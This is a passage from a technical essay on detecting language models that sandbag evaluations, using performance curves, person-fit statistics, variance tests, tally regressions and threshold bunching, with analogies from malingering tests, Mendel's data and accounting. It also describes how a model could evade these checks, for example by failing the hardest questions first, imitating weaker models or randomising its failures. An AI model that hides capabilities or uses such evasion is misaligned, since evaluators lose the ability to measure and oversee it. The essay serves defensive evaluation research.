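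A more serious possibility is that the evaluator has misjudged the difficulty of the forms. The suspect's two scores imply that the hard form is only 0.12 logits harder, with a standard error of 0.20. Its results would be consistent with honesty if the true difference were half a logit or less. The evaluator therefore needs to be confident that the difference is larger than that for models like the suspect, and testing several reference models from different developers can provide that confidence.

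Guessing makes the difference smaller. If every question has four options and a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, an unregulated score should not fall much below 25%. The weaker model would then score about 32% on the hard form instead of 19%. The gap is still over 20 points, but more guessing or fewer questions would make the check much less powerful.

This check also misses small amounts of withholding. Suppose a model could score 65% on the easy form but holds its score at 56%. On the hard form it could score only about 24%, well below its target, so it would withhold nothing. An honest model that scored 56% on the easy form would score about 18% on the hard one. Two hundred questions are too few to reliably distinguish 24% from 18%.

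### The plateau and the break

With more than two levels of difficulty, the evaluator can check the shape of the curve that accuracy follows as questions get harder. The table continues the example, with a target of 55%, a gain of 9 and an honest score of 90% on the easy form. It assumes that all questions in a form are equally hard and that no one can guess the answers.

| Form | Suspect's honest score | Suspect's measured score | Honest weaker model |
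|---|---|---|---|
| 3 logits easier | 99 | 59 | 97 |
| Easy form | 90 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| 1 logit harder | 77 | 57 | 34 |
| 1.79 logits harder | 60 | 55.5 | 19 |
| 2 logits harder | 55 | 55 | 16 |
| 3 logits harder | 31 | 31 | 7 |
| 4 logits harder | 14 | 14 | 3 |

The suspected model's score stays flat until the test is about 2 logits harder than the easy form, where its unregulated score drops to the target. At 3 logits it still scores 31%, more than four times the score of the weaker model that matched it on the easy form.

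Evaluators can also use scores beyond the break to estimate how much the model was hiding. A score of 31% is −0.80 logits, and adding back the 3 logits of extra difficulty gives 2.20, or 90% on the easy form. With 200 very hard questions, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is about 87% to 92%. This works only if the model keeps the same target throughout.

Very easy questions also help distinguish the suspect from the weaker model. On a form 3 logits easier, the weaker model gets almost everything right and the suspect gets 59%. A model that spoils 39% of its correct answers without regulating its score would also stand out, because it could never score above 61%, however easy the questions.

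A model that sees the whole test can avoid leaving this evidence by withholding its answers to the hardest questions first. It then gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, as an honest model would. This fails if the evaluator gives the easy and hard forms as separate tests, because holding the same target score on both produces the plateau again.

### Performance curves in people

Psychologists use similar curves to detect malingering, which is feigning an impairment to win compensation or avoid a trial. *Use of the VIP Test in Forensic Assessment*, a chapter in a manual from the test publisher Pearson, credits Rey with pioneering the method in 1941 by comparing people's results on easy tests, such as recognising words, and harder ones, such as recalling them.

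Richard Frederick developed the Validity Indicator Profile, a test with 100 problems in nonverbal reasoning and 78 on the meanings of words, each with two possible answers (Frederick and Crosby, *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile*, 2000). The scorer plots accuracy against average difficulty. An honest person's curve should start high and fall towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the problems become too hard. The test classifies people by how much effort they made and whether they were trying to answer correctly or incorrectly. It labels a high effort to answer incorrectly "malingering".

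Some of the test's measures compare people with their own best performance. If someone answers a long run of problems correctly, the scorer treats that as evidence of their ability, then looks for places where they did worse than they should have. A model's score supports the same inference when it stops holding steady. A model that gets 31% on very hard questions should get far more than 58.5% on the easy form.

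Pearson's *VIP Interpretive Report*, a sample of the output that a psychologist receives, shows the expected and actual curves on one chart. It marks a stretch of 52 positions along the curve as a "suppression sector", with a probability below 0.01%. The manual lists the suppression sector among the measures that compare a person's answers with guessing. A model that aims to score 55% can reach that target without ever scoring below the level of guessing, so an evaluator has to rely more on the shape of the curve.

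Frederick and Crosby developed the test on 944 people without a clinical condition and 104 having neuropsychological evaluations, then checked it on new groups, including 61 people with brain injuries and 49 at risk of malingering. *Performance Curve Classification of Invalid Responding on the Validity Indicator Profile* (Frederick, Crosby and Wynkoop, 2000) gave further evidence for the nonverbal part. According to Pearson, that study used more than 700 criminal defendants and 6,000 computer-generated curves. Error rates are hard to establish in people because researchers can seldom be sure who is feigning, but with language models they can build a model organism and know exactly what it is hiding.

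### The curve of a deliberately weakened model

Gan and colleagues plotted such a curve for their 4-billion-parameter model with the adjustable dial. They set the dial so that the model's accuracy on reasoning questions roughly matched that of the weaker model whose answers they had trained it on. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between a question's difficulty and answering it correctly.

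| Model | Overall accuracy | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% | −0.52 |
| Original model, dialled down | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% | −0.35 |
| Weaker model | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% | −0.60 |

The thirds leave out questions that every model or no model solved, so their average accuracy is below the overall accuracy. The dialled-down model got too many easy questions wrong and too many hard ones right. Its accuracy still followed difficulty slightly more closely than that of a model that lost correct answers at random, which would have had a correlation of −0.27.

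The difference on the hardest third is much larger than chance would produce, even though that third held fewer than 60 questions for the dialled-down model. But the comparison probably exaggerates how steeply a weaker model's accuracy falls with difficulty. The weaker model was one of the six used to estimate difficulty, so the questions it failed were rated harder partly because it had failed them. A fairer test would estimate difficulty without the weaker model's results.

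The method didn't always flatten the curve. On questions about using software tools, the dialled-down model's accuracy fell with difficulty much as the weaker model's did. Gan and colleagues attribute the flatter curve on reasoning to the model's tendency to favour one answer letter, which made it miss easy questions along with hard ones. That tendency doesn't apply to tool calls, which aren't answered with a single letter.

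### Person-fit

A curve averages over many questions. Person-fit statistics use every answer separately and ask how probable the whole pattern is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. One of the most popular is lz:

lz = Σ(X − P)w / √(ΣP(1 − P)w²), where w = ln(P/(1 − P)).

For each question, X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the probability of a correct answer from the item response formula. The weight w is positive for questions the test-taker should get right and negative for those it should get wrong, so failing an easy question or passing a hard one lowers the total. Dividing by the expected spread puts the result on a standard scale, where honest test-takers average about 0 and roughly 5% of them fall below −1.645.

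Suppose the evaluator combines the suspect's two forms into one test of 400 questions, on which the suspect scores 57% overall. An honest model with that score should get about 77.5% on the easy form and 36.5% on the hard one, or 155 and 73 correct answers. The suspect got 117 and 111. The weights are 1.24 for the easy questions and −0.55 for the hard ones, so the numerator is about −68. Dividing it by the expected spread of 8.2 gives an lz of about −8.3.

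Evaluators usually check only for low lz values, so a model could avoid detection by withholding its correct answers to the hardest questions first. The suspect could reach the same 57% this way, with 180 correct answers on easy questions and 48 on hard ones. Its lz would be about +5.4, which is also very improbable for an honest model.

The standard cutoff needs a correction because the evaluator uses the same answers to estimate the test-taker's ability and to compute lz. The answers therefore fit the estimate a little too well, so lz varies less than it should and the check flags too few people. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) gives a simpler derivation of an existing correction, which subtracts a term from the expected variance. The correction moves lz only from −8.3 to −8.5 in the example, but it could change the result in a borderline case.

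*Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* shows that the lz statistic is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to patterns such as choosing the same option every time. It is therefore well suited to detecting a model that spoils answers at random.

### A test on language models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the item response formula to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, and tried person-fit on part of one of them. They counted a response as correct if the benchmark rewarded it. Most of the benchmarks rewarded refusing a harmful request, so "ability" there meant something closer to strictness than skill.

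That part consisted of 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. A prompt told the models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every request. In others it applied only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers call these last two selective sandbagging.

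The test flagged a run if its lz was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff chosen to flag 10% of 171 models behaving normally. The textbook cutoff for 10%, based on the theoretical distribution of lz, is −1.28 and would have caught fewer sandbagging runs.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| After a trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
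| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit mostly missed the models that were cautious about everything, because their answers looked like those of a stricter model. The researchers therefore re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and checked whether it had moved further from its earlier value than the measurement error of such a short test could explain. This caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution, in which estimated ability had typically shifted by 1.69 logits. The two checks together caught 94–97% of the runs in each of the three conditions.

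A past result helps only if the model was not withholding answers at the time. If a new model has withheld answers since its first evaluation, its ability estimate will look stable. Combining two checks also combines their false alarms, so the 10% false-alarm rate applies only when person-fit is used alone.

Even at that rate, most flagged models would be honest if sandbagging is rare. If 20 models in 1,000 sandbagged selectively, person-fit would catch about 18 of them and also flag 98 honest ones, so only about one flagged model in six would be sandbagging. This is less of a problem for malingering tests, since an estimate cited by Pearson puts feigned impairment at 30% of disability cases. No one has a comparable figure for language models.

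The study also differs considerably from the case of a held score. The models followed an instruction to be cautious, which raised their scores on the harm benchmarks. They did not give wrong answers to hide a skill, aim for a particular score or try to evade the check. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that prompted models might be easier to catch than ones that scheme. The results show that person-fit can detect inconsistent behaviour in language models, but the detection rates probably don't apply to models that hide skills.

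### Innocent reasons for a flat curve

A flat curve near 100% is usually just a ceiling effect, and the remedy is to use harder questions. A model that scores 98% on 200 questions has made four mistakes, and two more or two fewer would change its estimated ability a great deal. Gan and colleagues report such a ceiling for strong models on their mathematics questions.

Errors in the answer key can lower the highest score a model can reach. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, even a perfect model will score about 90%. Such errors affect every model that takes the test, so the evaluator can check whether strong reference models level off at the same score.

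A weak model that has memorised test questions can answer hard ones it couldn't have worked out, which can flatten its curve. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured memorisation by comparing models' scores on the original questions and on reworded versions. They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording, after adjusting for the effect of rewording on a model without that training. The adjustment matters because, on one benchmark, even models that hadn't seen the original questions scored about 21 points lower on the reworded ones.

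They then looked at 47 public models from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The median effect was zero and the largest was 16.4 points, well short of the 36-point gap between the suspect's actual and expected scores on the hard form. Newer models might have memorised more, though. Rewording questions can also miss a model that learned a reworded version in training. Entirely new questions caught the models that Xiao and Cheng's first comparison had missed.

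Memorisation can also distort the difficulty estimates. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that contaminated questions had lower estimated difficulty and discrimination, while questions with writing errors or shortcuts to the answer had higher values of both. If many of the reference models have memorised a question, it will look easy to the evaluator but may still be hard for the suspect model.

Refusals often depend more on how dangerous a question sounds than on how hard it is. A model that refuses two-fifths of the questions in a test of cyberattack skills, easy and hard alike, can't score above 60%. The evaluator should count refusals separately and redraw the curve using only the questions the model tried to answer. If that curve falls normally, the plateau came from refusals, although the model's ability on the refused questions is still unknown.

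Length limits also lower scores, because a reasoning model may reach the limit before it answers. A model that fails to stop can miss even easy questions this way. Gan and colleagues found so many cut-off answers in programming that they reported a range instead of a single curve, with one end counting every cut-off answer as correct. An evaluator can do the same and check whether the plateau remains at both ends.

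Grading errors can flatten the accuracy curve at either end. A strict grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format lowers scores on easy questions, and a lenient one raises scores on hard questions. On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found signs of a minimum pass rate that didn't depend on ability, and suggested a lenient judge may have caused it. When Gan and colleagues had people examine model transcripts, about one in six turned out to be correct after all. This rate was almost the same for the dialled-down model and the weaker one, so it didn't distort the comparison between them.

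Finally, a model may have an unusual mix of skills. Heavy training on competition mathematics could make it good at problems that are hard for most models but only average at the rest. The formula gives each model a single ability, so this unevenness would show up as a strange pattern of answers. Keeping each curve to one narrow subject reduces the problem. If the same plateau then appears in several unrelated subjects, uneven skills become a less likely explanation.

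### Why an imitator passes

These checks detect only answers that a weaker model wouldn't give, so a model that imitates a weaker one well will pass them. If the suspect reproduced the answers of the weaker model in the example, it would score 58.5%, 19% and 7% on forms of increasing difficulty, and its lz would be unremarkable. More questions wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same normal-looking curve more precisely.

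*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models that hid their abilities and another team tried to detect them. Some of these models imitated weaker ones and evaded the detection methods that relied only on outputs. Harmless oddities in other models also caused false alarms.

Those researchers trained their models to imitate weaker ones. A model without that training would need to know which questions a weaker model fails, and Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that it couldn't judge this from how advanced or long a question looked. If it chose the wrong questions to fail, its accuracy curve would be too flat, as the dialled-down model's was. A model that had learned from weaker models' recorded answers could choose much better.

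## Checking whether scores vary too little

An honest model's score varies from test to test because it is lucky on some questions and unlucky on others. A model that counts its correct answers and steers towards a target removes much of this variation. An evaluator can therefore give a model many tests of similar difficulty and check whether its scores are closer together than luck would produce.

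Suppose a model takes 20 test forms of 50 questions each, and each form is given in a single conversation so that the model can keep count. It gets 25 questions right on 15 of the forms, 26 on three and 24 on two. Its average score is about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. To judge whether that spread is too small, the evaluator needs to know how much an honest model's scores would vary.

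### How much an honest score should vary

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, that question adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct answers. The score is that number divided by the number of questions, n. If the answers are independent,

variance of the score = Σp(1 − p)/n².

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, its score has a variance of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If it instead has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, it still averages 50%, but the standard deviation is only 4.2 points because the result on each question is more predictable.

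The simple binomial formula uses only the average accuracy and gives 7.1 points in both cases. An evaluator who applied it to forms with the same mix of easy and hard questions would expect too much variation and might wrongly accuse a model of regulating its scores.

The binomial figure is correct if each form is a fresh random draw from a large pool, because some forms will then contain more easy questions than others by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's answers to them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. The table shows the standard deviation, in points, of an honest model's scores when it averages 50% on forms of 50 questions.

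| Chance of a correct answer | Same or matched questions on every form | Fresh random questions on every form |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 90% on half, 10% on half | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 99% on half, 1% on half | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 0 | 7.1 |

Fresh random questions work better for this check because the evaluator doesn't need to know how difficult each question is, and a model that holds its score near a target has more variation to cancel. If some questions share a passage or a piece of code, an honest model's score will vary more than the table shows, so the check is less likely to flag it wrongly.

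### The lower-tail test

The evaluator adds up the squared distances of the scores from their average and divides the sum by the expected variance. For an honest model, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of forms because the evaluator estimates the average from the scores. The evaluator then checks whether the result is far enough below its expected value of 19 to fall in the lower tail of the distribution, whereas most chi-square tests use the upper tail.

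In the example, the squared distances add up to 19.8. If the forms are matched and the chances are 90% and 10%, the expected variance is 18 squared points, so chi-square is about 1.1. An honest model would get a value below 10.1 only 5% of the time, and a value as low as 1.1 about twice in a billion.

That tiny probability depends heavily on the assumed chances. If the model, answering honestly, had a 99% chance of getting each question right on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the other half, the same scores would give a chi-square of 10, which is barely suspicious. An evaluator using matched forms should therefore run them several times on reference models with similar scores, to see how much an honest model's answers vary between runs.

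Twenty forms are enough to detect only fairly strong regulation. The standard deviation has to be below about 73% of its expected value to fall in the lowest 5% of results from a model that doesn't regulate its scores. With 100 forms, the cutoff rises to 88%.

The scores must also come from single runs. Developers often average several runs, and averaging four runs of the same questions halves the standard deviation that comes from variation in the model's answers. An evaluator who compared those averages with the spread expected from single runs would find too little variation even in an honest model.

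Real models' scores would probably vary more than those in the example, because the models don't know for certain which of their answers are right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right when it tries, and it tries to answer 28 of the 50 and deliberately fails the other 22. Its score averages about 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. That would be noticeably lower than the 7.1 points expected with fresh random questions, but couldn't be reliably distinguished from the 4.2 expected with matched ones.

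### The trace of a running tally

A model that keeps a running tally becomes more likely to give a wrong answer after a run of correct ones. This affects the order of its right and wrong answers as well as the spread of its scores.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly when it tries, and learns after each one whether it was right. It follows a very simple rule. It deliberately fails the first question, and any later question where at least half of its answers so far are correct, and it tries on the rest. On a 50-question test, it gets exactly 25 right about 89% of the time. But it gets 90% of questions right after a wrong answer and only 10% after a right one. An honest model that averaged 50% on equally hard questions would get 50% right in both cases.

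A model could correct itself more gently. Suppose its chance of a correct answer falls by 5 percentage points for every correct answer it is ahead of its target pace, and rises by the same amount when it is behind. The standard deviation of its score is then about 3.2 points instead of 7.1, and no one would notice the pattern by reading through the answers. A regression can find it:

log-odds of a correct answer = c − b + γD.

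Here b is the difficulty of the current question, c is a constant for the model's general level, and D is the number of correct answers so far minus the number expected at the model's average rate. An honest model should have a γ near zero, and the gentle tally gives a γ of about −0.2. With 1,000 answers from 20 forms, the standard error is about 0.04, so the evaluator would usually detect the tally.

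An honest model can also produce a slightly negative γ, because the regression measures D against the model's own average. If the model did better than its average early on by chance, its later answers must be worse than that average. To allow for this, the evaluator can randomise the order of the questions before the test, then shuffle the recorded answers within each form thousands of times, keeping each answer with its question and recalculating γ each time. The original γ is suspicious only if very few of the shuffled orders give a γ at least as negative.

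Long conversations can cause a similar pattern. If a model's accuracy declines as the conversation grows, its later errors will tend to come after it has built up a surplus of correct answers. Adding each question's position to the regression helps separate this decline from a response to the tally.

### Mendel's peas

The best-known case of data that fit too well comes from Gregor Mendel's pea experiments of the 1850s and 1860s. His theory predicted ratios, such as three plants with a dominant trait for every one with the recessive trait. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), Fisher compared Mendel's counts with these predictions and found a total chi-square of 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom. By Fisher's calculation, only about 7 in 100,000 repetitions of the experiments would fit the theory at least that well. In *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*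 (2010), Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times and estimated the proportion at about 2 in 100,000.

Most of the individual experiments were unremarkable. A large experiment on three traits gave a chi-square of 15.3 on 26 degrees of freedom, which Fisher thought might happen in one genuine trial in 20. The evidence became strong only when Fisher added the experiments together. An evaluator can do the same with several tests, since independent chi-squares and their degrees of freedom can be summed.

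Fisher also found results that matched a mistaken prediction. To learn whether a plant with a dominant trait also carried the recessive one, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the recessive trait. A carrier has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of producing ten offspring that all show the dominant trait, and Mendel would have misclassified any that did. He should therefore have counted about 377.5 carriers among 600 plants, but he expected 400 and reported 399. The three-trait experiment showed a similar match, and Fisher put the chance of the combined deviation at 1 in 444.

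Mendel's counts were close to the ratio he expected rather than the true one. This is better evidence of bias than a close fit alone, because good luck would have brought the counts close to the true ratio. Similarly, a model's score is more suspicious if it stays near a number the model has been told when its score without manipulation should be different.

Fisher suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel, and did not conclude that Mendel himself had cheated. Mendel might instead have favored his theory when a seed was hard to classify, but Fisher pointed out that this couldn't explain the experiments that classified whole plants.

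Pires and Branco reviewed later defences of Mendel, including the idea that he stopped counting when the results looked good. They also proposed that he repeated experiments that fitted badly and reported only the better result. If he did this whenever the fit was among the worst 20% or so expected by chance, an overall fit as good as his would happen about a third of the time. Mendel did repeat one experiment, getting 60 to 40 the first time and 65 to 35 the second, but he reported both results.

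Evaluators can easily make this mistake with language models too. Someone sees an odd score, suspects a technical fault, reruns the test and keeps the more plausible result. The recorded scores will then vary too little even if the model is honest, so the evaluator needs a log of every run, including the discarded ones.

According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, Fisher's test would have been legitimate if someone had declared it before the biostatistician Weldon pointed out the close fit. This objection has some force, but allowing for a choice between the two tails only doubles the probability to 4 in 100,000, which is still very small. The objection matters more when an evaluator has tried dozens of statistics before finding a suspicious one. Evaluators should choose the test in advance or confirm the finding on new forms.

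### Smoothed returns and smoothed growth

Hedge funds report their returns every month, and investors treat steady returns as a sign of low risk. *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (Getmansky, Lo and Makarov, 2004) models each reported return as a weighted average of the true returns for that month and the months just before it. For example, if the true returns are independent and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reported returns have the same long-run average as the true ones but only 62% of their standard deviation, and consecutive months have a correlation of about 0.55.

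The correlation shows that something has smoothed the returns, but not that anyone did so deliberately. Some assets trade so rarely that they have no current market price, and a manager who values them honestly from old prices will produce the same pattern. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov considered this the most likely explanation for most of the correlation.

Smoothing spreads each month's luck over the following months, so good results tend to follow good results. A model that keeps a running tally of its score produces the opposite correlation, because it offsets earlier luck by making errors more likely after correct answers. An evaluator who finds that scores vary too little and that successive results are positively correlated should therefore suspect averaging somewhere in the reporting before suspecting the model.

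Economists have also questioned China's official growth figures, which were very stable. Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2016), in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?*, used Engel curves, which relate a household's income or total spending to the share it spends on particular goods. Richer households usually spend a smaller share on food, so a change in that share is separate evidence of whether people have become better off. With this method, they didn't have to decide how much growth ought to vary.

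The official figures did not match these spending patterns. Official inflation rose in the 2000s, but Nakamura and colleagues estimated that true inflation was even higher and that the official figures overstated consumption growth. In an earlier period, the official figures overstated inflation and understated consumption growth. They therefore made both inflation and consumption growth look smoother than they were.

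This method can mislead because spending shares can change for reasons other than income, such as a shift in tastes or new kinds of food in the shops, even if the official figures are right. Comparing a suspected score with results on a related task has a similar problem, because a model can have a real weakness in one task and not in the other. But the comparison is still useful, because it doesn't depend on guessing how steady the score should be.

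### An agent with a limited total

A model may keep its scores below a limit without aiming for a particular score. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) works out what an ideally rational agent would do in that case. It simulates the agent mathematically, without a language model, in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards.

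The evaluation has 50 tasks. On each task, the agent chooses one of five actions, and the evaluators score how dangerous the result is, from 0 to 90. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 on average and the least dangerous 2.4. The agent's objective favours high scores, but the evaluators shut it down if its running total reaches a limit. If the total stays below the limit, they release the agent, which can then use its preferred action freely for a further period. The best strategy at each point depends on the running total and the number of tasks left.

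With a limit of 1,000, the agent used its most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tasks, then switched to a mixture of weaker ones. With a limit of 200, it had to hold back sooner and chose the weakest action much more often. A model that behaved like this would score well on early tasks and badly on later ones. An evaluator who saw only the total would miss that drop, which is the most informative part of the record.

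Dyer and colleagues then tested whether the sequence of scores could distinguish this sandbagging agent from an incompetent one that always chose the weakest action. They used a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed scores are under each explanation. The most dangerous action has a 75% chance of scoring 90, while the weakest has a 1% chance. A 90 when the sandbagging agent would choose its most dangerous action is therefore 75 times as probable for that agent as for the incompetent one.

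They simulated 10,000 sequences for each explanation. With a limit of 500, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly for a wide range of periods of freedom after release. With a limit of 200, it became less reliable as that period grew. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless even when the period was fairly short.

The failure occurs because the weakest action would earn an average of 120 points over 50 tasks, so even an incompetent agent would often exceed a limit of 100. An agent determined to survive has little choice but to use the weakest action nearly all the time, and its scores then look the same as those of an agent that can do nothing else. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could make sandbagging easier to detect by keeping the agent from learning how strict the limit is, or how long it could act freely after release.

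The near-perfect result also depends on an easy comparison. An honest agent of middling ability would produce some high scores too, and the evaluator would have to distinguish it from the regulating agent by when those scores occur. The test assumes the evaluator knows how likely each score is under each action, and what limit the agent believes is in force. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and hide its ability in a way that is harder to recognise.

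### Held scores that vary normally

Evaluators often set a model to choose the most probable next word every time, which is called deterministic decoding. The model then gives the same answers whenever it sees the same questions in the same order. The expected and observed variance of its scores on a repeated form are both zero, so the lower-tail test can't be used. Using new questions on each form solves this problem, because even a model whose answers never vary will answer more questions correctly on some forms than on others.

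Repeating questions with non-deterministic decoding is only slightly better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that reruns reveal only prediction variance, and a model that answers consistently has little of it for regulation to remove.

Repeating the same questions can instead reveal too much variation. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly but deliberately fails enough of them at random to average 50%. Each question then has a 50% chance of a correct answer, and the standard deviation over repeated forms is 7.1 points. If an honest model with the same average would vary by only 4.2 points, the expected chi-square over 20 runs is about 53. Fewer than one honest model in 10,000 would produce a value that high.

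When each question is in a separate conversation, the model can only fail questions at random. Its scores on fresh random questions then vary by 7.1 points, as an honest model's would. The lower-tail test and the regression on earlier answers therefore work only when the model can see or remember those answers.

A model that can keep a tally could also add variation by choosing a slightly different target for each form. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate an honest distribution of responses as well as an honest level of accuracy. Such a model could also imitate the spread of honest scores. The regression might still detect it correcting towards each form's target. But if, before starting a form, the model chose at random which questions to fail, the regression would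 find very little.

If the model also needs to stay below a threshold, adding variation makes it exceed that threshold more often. With an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 4.2 points, it would score above a 55% threshold on about one form in eight. To make that rare without reducing the variation, it would have to lower its average.

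## Checking whether scores gather under a threshold

If a model keeps its scores below a known threshold, too many of them may fall just under it and too few just above. Economists look for the same pattern in tax returns, where many people report incomes slightly below the level at which a higher tax begins. They estimate how incomes would be distributed if the threshold didn't exist, then measure the excess just below it and the shortfall just above it.

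### Measuring a pile-up

Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) describes the usual method. The researcher sorts the figures into narrow bins, sets aside the bins near the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the counts in the rest. Extending the curve across the omitted bins gives an estimate of what they would hold without the threshold. If c is the observed count in a bin and ĉ is the count from the curve, the excess is

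B = Σ(c − ĉ),

summed over the omitted bins below the threshold. The same sum over the omitted bins above it comes out negative, and its size is the gap.

Suppose an evaluator has 400 test scores and a threshold of 55%. The curve predicts 20 scores in the two points below the threshold and 20 in the two points above, but the evaluator finds 34 and 8. That is an excess of 14 below the threshold and a gap of 12 above it. Counts of about 20 vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so both counts are roughly three standard deviations from the prediction.

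Kleven separates kinks, where the tax rate on extra income rises, from notches, where crossing the threshold costs a lump sum. A capability threshold that triggers restrictions is a notch. A notch should leave a gap above the threshold, because anyone who lands there would do better just below it. The gap should be about as large as the excess of scores just below the threshold, since the missing scores have only moved. Researchers use this match to estimate how far above the threshold the movement began.

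McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, tests for a jump exactly at the threshold. The researcher draws a fine histogram, fits a straight line to the bars on each side, giving nearby bars more weight, and extends both lines to the threshold. The test compares the two heights:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

A smooth distribution gives a θ near zero. With only the two bins in the example, θ is ln(8/34), or −1.45, and its standard error is about √(1/8 + 1/34) = 0.39, so θ is about 3.7 standard errors below zero.

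Both methods assume that the distribution would be smooth without the threshold. Scores on a 20-question test can't be smooth, because they only come in steps of 5 points. Reported incomes have a similar problem, because people like to give round numbers. A sensible precaution is to apply the same method at levels where there is no threshold and see whether it finds jumps there too.

### Company earnings and ambulance times

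Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, plotted the annual earnings of American companies as a share of their market value. Unusually few companies reported a small loss, and unusually many reported a small profit. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30–44% of the companies that would otherwise have reported a small loss had managed their accounts to show a profit. For companies that would otherwise have reported a small fall in earnings, the estimate was 8–12%.

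Durtschi and Easton objected in *Earnings Management?* (2005) that the shape of the distribution isn't enough to show that companies manage their earnings. Part of their argument is that dividing earnings by market value can create a gap just below zero. Suppose one company loses a cent per share and another earns a cent. Investors usually pay less for the loss-making company, say $1 a share against $5. Dividing by the share price turns the loss into −1% and the profit into 0.2%. The loss is now farther from zero than the profit, although neither company has altered its accounts. Durtschi and Easton also blamed the rules for including companies in the sample, and found no comparable break in earnings per share before the division. Burgstahler and Chuk argued in *Do Scaling and Selection Explain Earnings Discontinuities?* (2015) that these two effects don't account for the break.

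Test scores can go through similar adjustments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question biology test with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%, above the threshold. An evaluator checking whether scores gather under a threshold should therefore start with raw scores and include every run.

The ambulance case is stronger because inspectors checked the records. English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows that in some services the number of responses declined fairly smoothly past eight minutes, while in others it spiked just below eight minutes and then dropped sharply. The paper cites the inspectors' finding that a third of services had "corrected" longer times to less than eight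 minutes.

Services could also meet the target without leaving a spike by classing fewer calls as life-threatening, since slow responses to other calls didn't count. The share of calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. A density test misses this kind of gaming because the reclassified calls never enter the distribution. It would also miss a model whose failures the evaluator had excluded as invalid attempts.

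### Why one model's scores are rarely enough

A model may have only one score on the test that matters, whereas Burgstahler and Dichev had data on thousands of companies and an ambulance service answers thousands of calls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-to-one imbalance between the bins on either side of a threshold, an evaluator needs about 70 scores in those two bins. If those bins hold a tenth of all the scores, the evaluator needs about 700 tests.

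More scores don't help if they all lie on one side of the threshold. Taxpayers far above a notch usually leave their incomes alone because getting below it would cost them too much, so researchers can use those incomes to estimate the natural distribution. A model, by contrast, may lose nothing by withholding answers, so one capable of 90% may drop to 54% about as easily as one capable of 57%. If it does, all its scores fall below the threshold, and there are none above it to fit a curve to.

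The scores also show a sharp edge at the threshold only if the model can control them precisely. If a model answers each question in a separate conversation and aims for 50% to stay under 55%, its scores form an ordinary bell curve that passes smoothly through the threshold. The density test therefore works best on a model that can keep a tally as it answers.

An evaluator can pool scores from several tests by subtracting each test's threshold from its score, so that all the thresholds line up at zero. Each source of extra scores has its own difficulty:

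- Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, should improve gradually. A run of checkpoints that climbs to 54% and stops there, while related skills keep improving, is suspicious. But neighbouring checkpoints are so alike that 20 of them contain much less information than 20 separate models.
- Subtests help only if each has a threshold of its own. A model that cares about the total has no reason to stay below 55% on every part.
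- Repeated forms are easy to produce, but one honest model's scores on them cover a narrow range. If that range doesn't reach the threshold, the forms say nothing about a pile-up.

If scores pooled from several companies' models gather just under a threshold, either the models or their developers could have caused it. A developer might stop training just short of the threshold, or rerun a test that came out slightly above it.

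### Changing the announced threshold at random

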